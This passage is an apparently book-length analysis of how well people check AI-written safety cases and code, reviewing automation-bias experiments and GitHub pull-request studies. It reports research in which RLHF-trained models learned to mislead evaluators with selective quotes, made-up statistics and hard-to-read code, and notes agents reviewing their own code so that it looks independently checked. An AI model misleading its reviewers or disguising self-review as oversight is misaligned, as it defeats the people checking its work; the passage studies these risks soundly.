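The models so far concern how hard a reviewer looks. *The Competence Shadow*, by the independent researcher Umair Siddique, is about what the reviewer thinks of looking for. Siddique measures the quality of a hazard analysis as the share of a system's real safety issues that it identifies. In his example, a person working alone finds 85 percent of them and the AI finds 65 percent. When the person starts from the AI's analysis, four mechanisms reduce the chance of finding what it missed:

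- Scope framing: the AI's categories define what counts as a hazard. For a robot that cares for elderly people, the draft might cover collisions and mechanical failures, and the reviewer might never think about how someone with dementia would respond to a warning signal. The reviewer keeps 80 percent of the possible hazards in view.
- Attention: checking what is on the page is easier than searching for what is missing, so only 30 percent of the effort goes to the search.
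- Confidence: reviewers doubt a hazard that the AI did not list, and keep only 70 percent of those they think of.
- Time: managers who see the AI finish in minutes shorten the schedule, leaving 60 percent of the original time.

Multiplied together, these factors cut the reviewer's ability to find missing issues to about a tenth of its usual level. The AI's draft covers 0.65 of the issues, and the reviewer finds 0.10 × 0.85 of the remaining 0.35, for a total of 0.68. The reviewer would have found 0.85 working alone.

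Siddique compares this serial arrangement, called draft-first review, with three others. In independent analysis, people and the AI work separately and someone merges the results. In tool augmentation, the AI only formats and cross-references. In human-first review, a person completes an analysis and the AI then looks for gaps. The table gives his results, followed by what his formulas produce for one reviewer with the full time and with the 40 percent cut.

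| Arrangement | Published result | One reviewer, full time | One reviewer, 40 percent less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Draft-first review | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Independent analysis | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Tool augmentation | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Human-first review | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

### Checking the model

Nobody has measured the four percentages in safety work. Siddique chose them as plausible illustrations, says so, and calls for studies to replace them.

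Some of the published comparisons are also uneven. The 0.88 for independent analysis comes from three people, while the 0.68 for draft-first review comes from one. Three draft-first reviewers would reach 0.73, and one person working independently of the AI would reach 0.84. The gap is still about 15 points when the number of people is equal, but independent analysis by one person no longer scores higher than the 0.85 for a person without AI. Adding a separate AI analysis should not lose any issues. The score is lower because the formula for independent analysis deducts 12 points for blind spots everyone shares, while the figure for a person alone includes no such deduction. With the AI removed, the same formula gives one person 0.775 instead of 0.85.

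Time makes a larger difference. Siddique says shorter schedules affect human-first review too, but his calculation leaves this out. With the same 40 percent cut, human-first review falls to 0.67, slightly below draft-first review. The cut hardly affects draft-first review because the reviewer was contributing so little to begin with. On these numbers, a company would gain nothing by adopting human-first review and then shortening the schedule.

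The paper also miscalculates the point at which draft-first review matches the unaided person. It puts this point at the AI finding 74 percent of the issues by itself, but its own formula gives about 84 percent. The existence of such a threshold also undercuts the paper's claim that the outcome depends entirely on how people use the tool and not on how capable it is. If the AI found 95 percent of the issues, draft-first review would score at least 0.95 even if the reviewer contributed nothing. Human-first review would score 0.92, because in the model, reviewers accept every AI finding when the AI goes first but only 70 percent when it goes second. This difference in acceptance rates is another untested assumption, and it puts draft-first review ahead of human-first review once the AI finds more than about 91 percent of the issues.

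The model also counts only missed issues. A draft that listed every conceivable hazard would get a perfect score, and the wrong leak limit in the Idaho trial would not lower the score. The 70 percent of effort that reviewers spend verifying the draft counts as wasted, although verifying is how they would catch a false statement. Someone approving a safety case has to find both missed issues and false statements, so the model probably understates the value of verifying the draft.

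A more modest conclusion does not depend on the invented percentages. If an AI finds 65 percent and a person finds 85 percent, draft-first review does worse than the person alone unless the reviewer keeps at least two-thirds of their normal ability to find what the draft left out. Whether reviewers keep that much is an empirical question. As the AI improves, draft-first review can do better than the person alone, but a reviewer who has lost most of that ability still adds almost nothing to the AI's analysis.

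### What would have to be measured

An older model is easier to test because it needs fewer numbers. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied people who read breast X-rays with software that marks suspicious areas. They split the reader's failure rate into the rate when the software is right and the rate when it is wrong, each weighted by how often that case occurs. The rate when the software is wrong already combines the effects of framing, attention and confidence, so nobody has to separate them.

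They also warn that people and software may find the same cases difficult. If each misses 20 percent of cancers, together they miss 4 percent when their errors are independent, but 20 percent when they miss the same ones. Siddique's formula for draft-first review leaves out this overlap. It assumes that, before the four mechanisms apply, a reviewer would find 85 percent of the issues the AI missed, even though those may well be the hardest ones.

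In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) had 20 readers examine 60 sets of X-rays with marks from detection software. Thirty sets showed cancer, and the software had failed to mark 20 of those cancers correctly. On average, the readers recalled only 52 percent of the patients with cancer for further tests. Nineteen other readers, who saw the same X-rays without the software's marks, did significantly better, especially on the cancers the software had missed. The researchers did not assign readers at random, so some of the difference may come from the readers themselves. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people missed fewer cancers when they searched before seeing the computer's marks.

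A comparable study of safety cases would need a system whose hazards engineers already know from years of incidents. The AI may have been trained on the accident reports, so the researchers would have to delete some known hazards from its draft and add some false statements. They would then randomly assign safety engineers to work without the draft, to read it first, or to read it after writing their own analysis, all with the same number of hours. Comparing how many of the deleted hazards each group found would directly measure how much the draft keeps reviewers from noticing what it omits. The researchers would also need to count the false statements each group caught and the sound claims it wrongly rejected. The flaw rate of real drafts would have to come from separate audits, because the researchers would have chosen how many flaws to plant.

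## Experiments on people checking AI advice and AI-written text

Nobody has run that experiment on safety engineers, but researchers have run smaller, similar ones. They gave people advice or text that appeared to come from a machine, made some of it wrong, and counted how often people accepted the errors. Many of the participants were doctors, and others were programmers, management consultants and members of the public.

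### Doctors given wrong advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0 percent of the time. Seeing an ordinary AI model's predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if the predictions came with explanations based on the X-ray. Predictions from a model deliberately given a systematic bias cut their accuracy by 11.3 points. With explanations, the loss was 9.1 points, but the difference could be due to chance.

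On these figures, the gain from good predictions and the loss from biased ones cancel out when about one in five predictions is biased. If fewer are biased, clinicians are more accurate on average with the AI, even though they are bad at noticing when it is wrong. So a study that reports only average accuracy can make human checking look much better than it is.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct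 19.8 percent of the time and the most experienced 45.5 percent.

That gap is probably larger than the harm the wrong suggestions did. Nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so we don't know how often the radiologists would have been right about those 12 on their own. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated and that the figures cannot be applied directly to practice.

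A rating is also much less persuasive than a paragraph of reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of advice from a language model. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians worked through six fictional cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70 percent did. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the advice. Those assigned the flawed advice averaged 73 percent on diagnostic reasoning, against 85 percent for the others.

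All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, but it did not make them immune. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped at all.

### What experience protects against

The safety engineers who approve a reactor or a vehicle are usually experienced, so it matters whether experience helps people check AI output. Dratsch and colleagues found that it partly does. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that was not there. The table gives both results by level of experience.

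| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Brain scans rated normal, no AI | Brain scans rated normal, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The false findings had no visible effect on the most experienced readers of brain scans. But a false finding, which can lead to a commission error, is easier to catch than an omission, because the reader can look at the marked spot and see that nothing is wrong there.

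AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a study of missed cancers by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. Ten people who read mammograms for the British screening programme examined a set of cases without AI, then examined them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The final set of 60 cases included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The median reader caught 71 percent of those cancers without the tool and 39 percent with it. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, according to *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues.

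Part of the drop may have occurred because the readers became more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would reduce both kinds of mistake on healthy patients but increase missed cancers. Consistent with this, they correctly cleared 39 percent of the healthy patients the tool had wrongly flagged, up from 21 percent. Eye tracking showed that, on the cancers the tool had missed, the readers' gaze settled on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47, and for 0.54 seconds at a time instead of 0.56. These changes are small compared with the 32-point fall in detection, so the readers may have looked at nearly as much of the image as before but been reassured because the tool flagged nothing.

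The two studies suggest that experience helps an approver catch a wrong statement, like the boric acid in the Idaho chapter, more than it helps them catch an omission, like the shuttle's battery. But the samples are small, with ten readers and 14 missed cancers, and the studies concern different diseases.

### Whether explanations help

Making the AI show its reasons gave Jabbour's clinicians little protection against wrong advice, but it helped radiologists in another experiment. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how Pesapane and colleagues gave radiologists manipulated AI recommendations. Radiologists who saw the wrong recommendation first followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1 percent). When it came with a heatmap showing which parts of the image had influenced it, they followed it in 17.8 percent.

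The two results may differ because the participants had different levels of experience reading medical images. A heatmap exposes an error only to someone who can tell that the highlighted area is unrelated to the disease. Radiologists read images for a living, whereas Jabbour's participants were general hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

A third result comes from an experiment in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, where 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent, and adding explanations raised it to 88.5 percent, which was not a significant further gain. This looks discouraging, but it is hard to interpret because the experiment measured overall accuracy. If explanations help mainly when the AI is wrong, and the AI is seldom wrong, the benefit would barely change that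 figure.

In a safety case, the closest equivalent to a heatmap is a citation that links a claim to the passage or test log it is based on. By analogy, the citation should help an approver who opens the source and understands it, but it cannot point to a hazard that the draft leaves out.

### Fluent text that is wrong

Consultants' work is closer to reading a safety case than reading a scan is, since consultants have to reach a recommendation from documents. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested 758 staff of Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited GPT-4, those who used it worked faster and produced better answers. The researchers also designed one task that the model was likely to get wrong. Consultants had to advise a fictional company which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet looked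 complete, but the correct answer depended on details in the notes.

Consultants without AI got this task right about 84 percent of the time. Those with GPT-4 got it right 60 to 70 percent of the time, and the group with extra training in using the model was at the lower end of that range. Graders also rated the quality of the AI users' recommendations more highly, even when the recommendations were wrong. An approver who receives such a recommendation is reading a well-written case for the wrong answer, from a colleague who had the evidence against it.

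Training can also make wrong text more convincing. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Usually a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict people's ratings and supplies ratings in their place. The model being trained may learn to produce answers that raters approve of even when they are wrong.

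In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people check the output of two small models of the time. For the first, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. They had the passage, but at about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) it was too long to read in that time. For the second, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program worked, and they could run it and write their own tests.

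In both tasks, the evaluators accepted more answers after RLHF, although the answers were barely more correct. The researchers then looked at questions that the models got wrong both before and after training. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators caught fell from 59 to 35 percent with one reward model and from 53 to 30 percent with another. On the programming task it fell from 70 to 52 percent, even though evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

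After training, the evaluators' usual checks were less likely to catch wrong answers. Before, an argument might start by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other. The later arguments were more consistent, and they contained selective quotes from the passage or made-up statistics. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests, which the wrong programs now often passed.

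Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later re-examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that the training software had cut the passages so short that, in about 87 percent of cases, the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model was not given the passages at all. Under those conditions, training could only teach the model to sound right. When they used a newer model and supplied the full passages, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent and the problem disappeared. They repaired only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests on people. In the programming task, the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and the limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

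The original team replied in the critique's version on the forum LessWrong, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*. They said that such cutting is common in popular training software, and that withholding the passage imitates the conditions of real raters, who have no time to check a long article.

The critics are right that the experiment does not support the original headline claim, that ordinary, well-run RLHF makes models misleading. But their objection is about how the misleading answers arose, and it does not undermine the finding that people caught far fewer errors once a model had been trained to sound right. The conditions of the faulty experiment could easily recur with safety cases. If a vendor tunes a drafting tool using records of which drafts were approved, and the approvers seldom open the test logs, the tool will be rewarded for plausible text in the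 same way.

The length of an explanation can also mislead people, even without any such training. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 members of the public to read a language model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was correct. Some explanations were long, some were short (around 24 to 34 words), and some were bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations.

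Steyvers and colleagues found that people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations than with bare statements. The researchers measured this as the probability that a person gives more credence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. The models' internal probabilities scored around 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about which answers to doubt that the models' ordinary explanations did not convey.

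The researchers then selected the responses in which the model's wording matched its internal confidence, with "I am not sure" for doubtful answers and "I am sure" for confident ones. People's estimates became more accurate, which suggests that a drafting tool should mark its lowest-confidence claims. But the participants did not answer the questions any better, because most of them did not know the subjects. Knowing that a claim is doubtful helps an approver only if they, or someone they can call on, can check it.

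### Reviewers who follow the machine's list

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, came closer to measuring a detection rate for document review. They planted 48 problems in 12 small programs, from duplicated code to serious bugs, and recruited 29 programmers with professional experience to find them. For each program, some reviewers had no help, some had a review written by ChatGPT, and some had a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote this last review themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it to look machine-made. They compared 72 completed reviews, 24 from each condition.

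The unaided reviewers found a median of 50 percent of the planted problems, even though they were experienced, the programs were short, and they had little or no deadline pressure.

The reviewers who started from ChatGPT's review also found a median of 50 percent. But ChatGPT had already found 42 percent on average, so the reviewers added very little. If the median and the average are treated as comparable, they found roughly 14 percent of the problems ChatGPT had missed. Working alone, they would have found up to half of those problems, or fewer if ChatGPT tended to miss the ones that people also find hard. Siddique's competence shadow model predicts this loss, but the estimate is rough because there were only 24 reviews of each kind. According to the researchers' statistical model, the AI review could have halved or nearly doubled the odds of finding a given problem.

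The lines that reviewers commented on support the same reading. Those with ChatGPT's review mostly commented on the lines it had named. Across all 24 reviews they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the unaided reviewers, although a typical review covered about as many lines in both groups. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes the same pattern in radiology. Jessie Gommers and colleagues found that radiologists with AI support looked longer at the areas it flagged and less at the rest of the breast. Gommers considers this a benefit because it helps radiologists set priorities, which is true when the flags are in the right places.

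The programmers with ChatGPT's review reported more problems, 11.8 on average against 7.7, but the extra ones were mostly minor. They kept 89 percent of ChatGPT's comments. A manager who counted comments would conclude that AI had made the reviews more thorough.

Starting from ChatGPT's review did not make reviewers faster. They took 56 minutes on average, compared with 42 for unaided reviews, though the difference was not statistically significant. Even the reviewers with the complete list took 57 minutes, since they still had to read each comment and check it against the code. They kept essentially all of the correct comments, so people can verify a list well when it is right and they have time. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the machine's comments only after they have finished their own review.

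In this experiment the machine reviewed someone else's work, whereas an approver of an AI-written safety case reads the machine's own work. In both cases the person starts from a text in which the machine has already chosen which topics deserve attention, so the result probably carries over. The programs were at most 528 lines long, though, and a reviewer could in principle have read every line twice. A reader of a 200-page safety analysis needs the machine's guidance more and will probably depend on it more.

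### When people and AI do better together

People did badly in the experiments described so far. The best contrary evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary breast screening or to screening with AI. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk, and only the riskiest went to two radiologists, who could also see the software's marks. Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in ordinary screening, with about the same rate of false alarms and 44 percent less reading. Cancers found between screening rounds, some of which the radiologists had missed, were no more common in the AI group.

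AI can improve screening even when radiologists miss many of the cancers that it misses, as long as it misses few. Suppose radiologists alone find 74 percent of cancers. With AI, they find 85 percent of the cancers it flags but only 40 percent of those it misses. If the AI misses one cancer in ten, they find 80.5 percent overall, even though they have become much worse at catching the AI's errors.

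A health service can reasonably accept that trade. Each missed cancer is a tragedy, but the service screens thousands of women, and more of them now get an early diagnosis. Someone approving a reactor decides about one system, where a single missed flaw may matter more than any number of well-written chapters, so the 40 percent is the more important number for that person.

People checking AI advice can also err by not following it when it is right. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help. They corrected a wrong diagnosis in 477 cases (9.1 percent) and confirmed a right one in 4,327. The AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 cases. If the remaining 460 diagnoses ended up wrong, as the numbers imply, then the pathologists did not follow the AI in at least 340 cases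 where it was right, and they would have done better to trust it more.

When an AI is better at a task than a person, the two together often do worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. The combination beat both when the person was the better one, and fell short of the AI when the AI was better. The losses were in tasks that required a decision, such as classifying an image. In tasks that required people to create something, such as text, the results pointed towards a gain.

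Trials with language models have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two by Goh and colleagues. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone did well. In the second, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone. The paper also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians improved whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own, but again did not reliably beat the AI alone.

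These results are less damaging to human approval than they seem, because the experiments count both kinds of human error equally, while a safety approver is there mainly to avoid accepting a flawed safety case. An approver who wrongly objects to a correct case causes a delay, and the company can answer the objection, whereas a doctor who wrongly overrides a correct AI gives the patient a wrong diagnosis. Delays do matter, but a reviewer who catches a few serious flaws can be worth having even if the average quality of the decisions falls.

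Approvers face the problem Vaccaro and colleagues describe, that a person adds least when the AI is better at the task. It may be possible to choose approvers who know things the AI doesn't. An engineer who has maintained the hospital's shuttles for ten years may write a much worse safety case than a current model and still be the only one who knows that two systems share a battery.

### From minutes to months

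Most of these tasks took minutes, and the longest took about an hour. A regulator may spend months on a safety case. Stein (2026) argues that slow review benefits from more time and more layers of review than these experiments allowed, but suffers more from habituation, loss of skill and diffused responsibility. The experiments are relevant to some of these factors.

More time can help. In Wen's reading task, evaluators who had three minutes, a long passage and a persuasive wrong argument did poorly. The correct answers to the same questions came from groups of three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit.

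But months of review can still leave only minutes per claim. If a safety case contains 2,000 checkable statements and one approver has three full working weeks to check them, the approver has less than four minutes for each. That is close to the time limit in Wen's experiment. More time also helps only if people use it to look in new places. Tufano's reviewers tended to take longer when they had ChatGPT's comments, and they spent the extra time reading and checking those comments.

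Additional reviewers help less when they miss the same things, which is more likely if they all start from the same AI draft. Tufano found that reviewers who started from the same machine-written text covered fewer lines of code between them. A third signature on the same document would probably add less protection than the organisation expects.

None of these experiments lasted long enough to measure habituation, and they probably understate it. In Dratsch's main set, 30 percent of the suggestions were wrong, and half of the AI predictions that Jabbour's clinicians saw came from the biased model. Someone who approves AI-written documents for years may see hundreds of sound ones between seriously flawed ones. On the other hand, participants in an experiment know that no patient will suffer if they are careless. An approver who would be named in an accident report has a reason to try harder,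 at least for a while.

Loss of skill also takes years, but Steyvers' participants suggest where it could lead. In the experiments with multiple-choice questions, they gave the same answer as the model 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. They were free to overrule the model but lacked the knowledge to do so well. Engineers who no longer write safety cases could slowly end up in the same position, even if they keep their job titles and formal powers.

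Diffused responsibility is harder to see in a laboratory, where each participant usually works alone. In a company, the safety engineer may assume that the regulator will check the numbers, while the regulator may assume that the engineer already has. Such assumptions may partly explain why leaders in the TRADESAFE survey reported many more independent reviews than safety professionals did. Companies can try to counter this by requiring reviewers to record their own analysis or take personal responsibility for what they approve.

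A slow review also lets the approver ask for more evidence. Hardly any of these experiments allowed that. A doctor reading a vignette, for example, cannot order another scan. An approver with three months can ask the shuttle's manufacturer to repeat the braking test with the battery disconnected, but only if it occurs to them that the battery might matter.

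## Repository data on how people review AI-written code

Many programmers who approve AI-written code in their ordinary work leave a public record, and unlike participants in an experiment, they usually don't think about being watched. On GitHub, the largest site for developing software together, anyone who wants to change a project opens a pull request, which shows the proposed change line by line against the existing code. Other people can comment on the whole request or on single lines, ask for revisions, and formally approve it. A maintainer, someone with authority over the project, then merges the change or closes the request without merging it.

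Merging a pull request is like approving a safety case on a smaller scale, since one person's decision puts somebody else's work into use, but it happens far more often. AIDev, a dataset that Hao Li, Haoxiang Zhang and Ahmed Hassan published in 2025, covers more than 932,000 pull requests and labels those that came from coding agents, which are AI systems that can edit files, run tests and open a pull request with little human help. Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, reports that the proportion of GitHub projects where such agents are active has more than doubled since late 2025.

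The repository data show how often people got involved and what they did, but not what share of flaws they caught, because nobody knows which of these changes had flaws. Tufano's experiment could measure that share because its problems were planted.

### How often a person takes part

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examines who commented on 33,596 AI-written pull requests in AIDev. All came from projects with at least 100 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity. Sixty-one percent of the pull requests had no recorded review. Of those with a review, 59 percent had comments only from AI tools. People took part in reviewing just 16 percent of all the pull requests.

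This suggests widespread rubber-stamping, but maintainers may merge human-written code without comment too. Duma and colleagues therefore also compared AI-written and human-written requests within the same projects. The table gives their counts as shares of all requests in each group.

| | AI-written, all projects | AI-written, shared projects | Human-written, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
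| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Review by AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Review by people only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Review by both | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Any human involvement | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the shared projects, people took part in 30 percent of AI-written requests and 31 percent of human-written ones. The low overall figure comes from the other 23,980 AI-written requests, which were in projects that had no human-written requests in the comparison. Seventy-four percent of these 23,980 requests had no review, and people took part in about 10 percent. Many of these projects may have a single active developer, who tells the agent what to write and then merges the result. If so, human-written code there would probably go unreviewed too, but there is not enough data to confirm this.

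People's role in reviews differed more than how often they took part. Human-written requests were about three times as likely as AI-written ones to be reviewed only by people. On AI-written requests, 26 percent of people's comments were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting failure, compared with under 2 percent on human-written ones. Excluding instructions to agents and other automated tools, AI-written requests averaged 0.43 human comments and human-written ones 0.74. These counts still include remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me).

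A person who tells an agent to fix a bug may have read the code carefully, since somebody had to notice the bug first. But a request also counts as having human involvement if a person's only comment told the agent to rerun the tests. So the share of AI-written requests that somebody evaluated in writing is probably below 30 percent, even in the shared projects.

Other features of the data make human review look rarer than it is. Duma and colleagues treat a request without comments as unreviewed, although a maintainer may have read and approved it silently. They also seem to have used only one of AIDev's three tables of review activity. Their total of 39,122 comments on AI-written requests is exactly the number that Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, report for that table. The other two appear to hold formal reviews and comments on specific lines.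 Watanabe and colleagues used all three, removed bots and blank entries, and found feedback on 7,408 of the 33,596 requests, or 22 percent. Some of the blank entries were probably approvals without a written comment, so people may have looked at more than 22 percent of the requests.

### More discussion but faster merging

Other studies seem to show people paying more attention to AI-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code in 300 GitHub projects. In reviews started by a person, conversations were 11.8 percent longer when an AI agent had written the code.

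The average rose from 1.76 comments to about 1.97. It excludes requests that maintainers merged without commenting on any line, so a project could merge nine AI-written changes without line comments, discuss the tenth at length, and still appear thorough on this measure.

Some of the extra comments also came from the agents. In one 16-turn conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request. The agent offered to create one, then said it could not. The reviewer ended by wishing that it would "tell me *before* you offer to do something that you cannot do". Those turns added comments without anyone checking the code more carefully.

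Zhong and colleagues also sorted reviewers' opening comments by type. Questions about context, reasons or design, such as "Why are we removing the MockTokenCredential in playback?", made up 31 percent of people's comments on human-written code but only 17 percent on AI-written code. A drop in such questions matters more than an extra fifth of a comment, because an approver who asked why the driverless shuttle's brake should still work when the computer fails might discover the shared battery.

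One possible explanation for the drop is that reviewers doubt an agent has reasons worth asking about. Another is that the agent's description has already answered the question. However, reviewers do say they value reasons. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, who said they were more willing to review an AI-written request if it had a rationale grounded in the project, a limited scope, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and an identifiable person responsible for it. These are stated preferences, and a reviewer who is short of time may not act on them.

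*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged AI-written requests with the same number of human-written ones from the same Python projects and periods. The AI-written requests had more comments on average (2.24 against 1.54), but maintainers merged them faster. Both differences are very small. The median was one comment in both groups, and a small number of heavily discussed requests raised the AI average. If you picked one request at random from each group, the chance that the AI-written one had more comments would be only about 14 percentage points higher than the chance that the human-written one did.

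Averages over AIDev also depend heavily on OpenAI's agent, Codex. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found that maintainers merged 28.3 percent of AI-written requests within a minute. Codex opened about 65 percent of the requests in that paper's data and accounted for about 98 percent of these instant merges. The table combines these figures with those of Watanabe and colleagues, who measured completion time up to when somebody merged or closed the request.

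| Agent | Merged | Median time to completion | Merged within a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 0.02 hours | 42.9% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 0.90 hours | not reported |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 1.95 hours | 2.9% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 8.91 hours | 1.0% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 13.0 hours | 0.1% |

The median instant merge changed 68 lines. Nobody can review 68 lines properly in under a minute, but the developer may have already read them in the agent's own window and opened the request as a formality. A fast approval is suspicious only if the approver had not seen the work before. Similarly, a safety approver who has attended every design meeting could reasonably sign within an hour of receiving the final document.

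Copilot's pull requests made up about 15 percent of those in Dao's data but drew 57 percent of the comments that Watanabe and colleagues analysed. A researcher will therefore find long discussions in a sample of mostly Copilot pull requests and almost none in a sample of mostly Codex ones.

The studies also identify AI-written code differently. Zhong and colleagues go by the account that opened the pull request. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues identify Codex's work by its branch name and Claude Code's by a line in the description, because people often open these requests from their own accounts. Zhong's human-written group therefore probably contains some AI-written code. Zhong's sample also includes only projects that closed pull requests every month for almost four years and had AI tools review at least 100 of them, so it leaves out the small projects where Duma and colleagues probably found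 most of the silence.

The mix of agents also makes it harder to interpret Watanabe and colleagues' finding that reviewers finish faster when a request has a well-structured description. If a tidy layout made people approve things sooner regardless of content, that would be a problem for safety cases, because language models produce tidy layouts easily. But Codex was the only one of the five agents that often used headings and lists, and it also made smaller changes. The data cannot separate the effect of its headings from the effects of its other differences, and Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that simpler changes or better code could explain the faster reviews.

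### When AI tools do the reviewing

In the shared projects, AI tools were the only reviewers of 41 percent of AI-written requests and 35 percent of human-written ones. Many projects run these tools automatically on every request, so a tool's comment does not mean that anyone wanted a review or read the comment.

Zhong and colleagues found that at least 85 percent of the conversations an AI tool started ended with its first comment. Developers adopted 16.6 percent of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested, compared with 56.5 percent of those that people suggested. Developers may have read the AI suggestions and sensibly rejected most of them, or not read them at all. An approver who sees that a document has passed an AI review would need to know whether people in that organisation usually read the AI's comments.

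Developers may be more likely to act on an AI review if they asked for it. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, examined more than 22,000 comments by 16 review tools, most of which used models that are now old. Comments led to changes more often when a developer had started the tool by hand than when it ran automatically. Developers probably also start the tool by hand when they already suspect a problem, which could also explain the difference.

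Zhong's data also contain 928 conversations in which an AI tool reviewed code from an AI agent's account. In 94 percent of them, the agent was reviewing its own code. The sample is small and unusual, but it shows that some AI systems already check their own work. On a list of completed reviews, these self-reviews can look the same as independent checks.

### What gets past review

If people check AI-written code too lightly, flaws should turn up in it later. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) looked for such flaws in 302,600 commits (saved changes) that openly credited an AI assistant. They ran automatic code checkers on each file just before and just after the commit, which let them attribute new problems to the AI. Then they checked whether each problem remained in the project's latest version.

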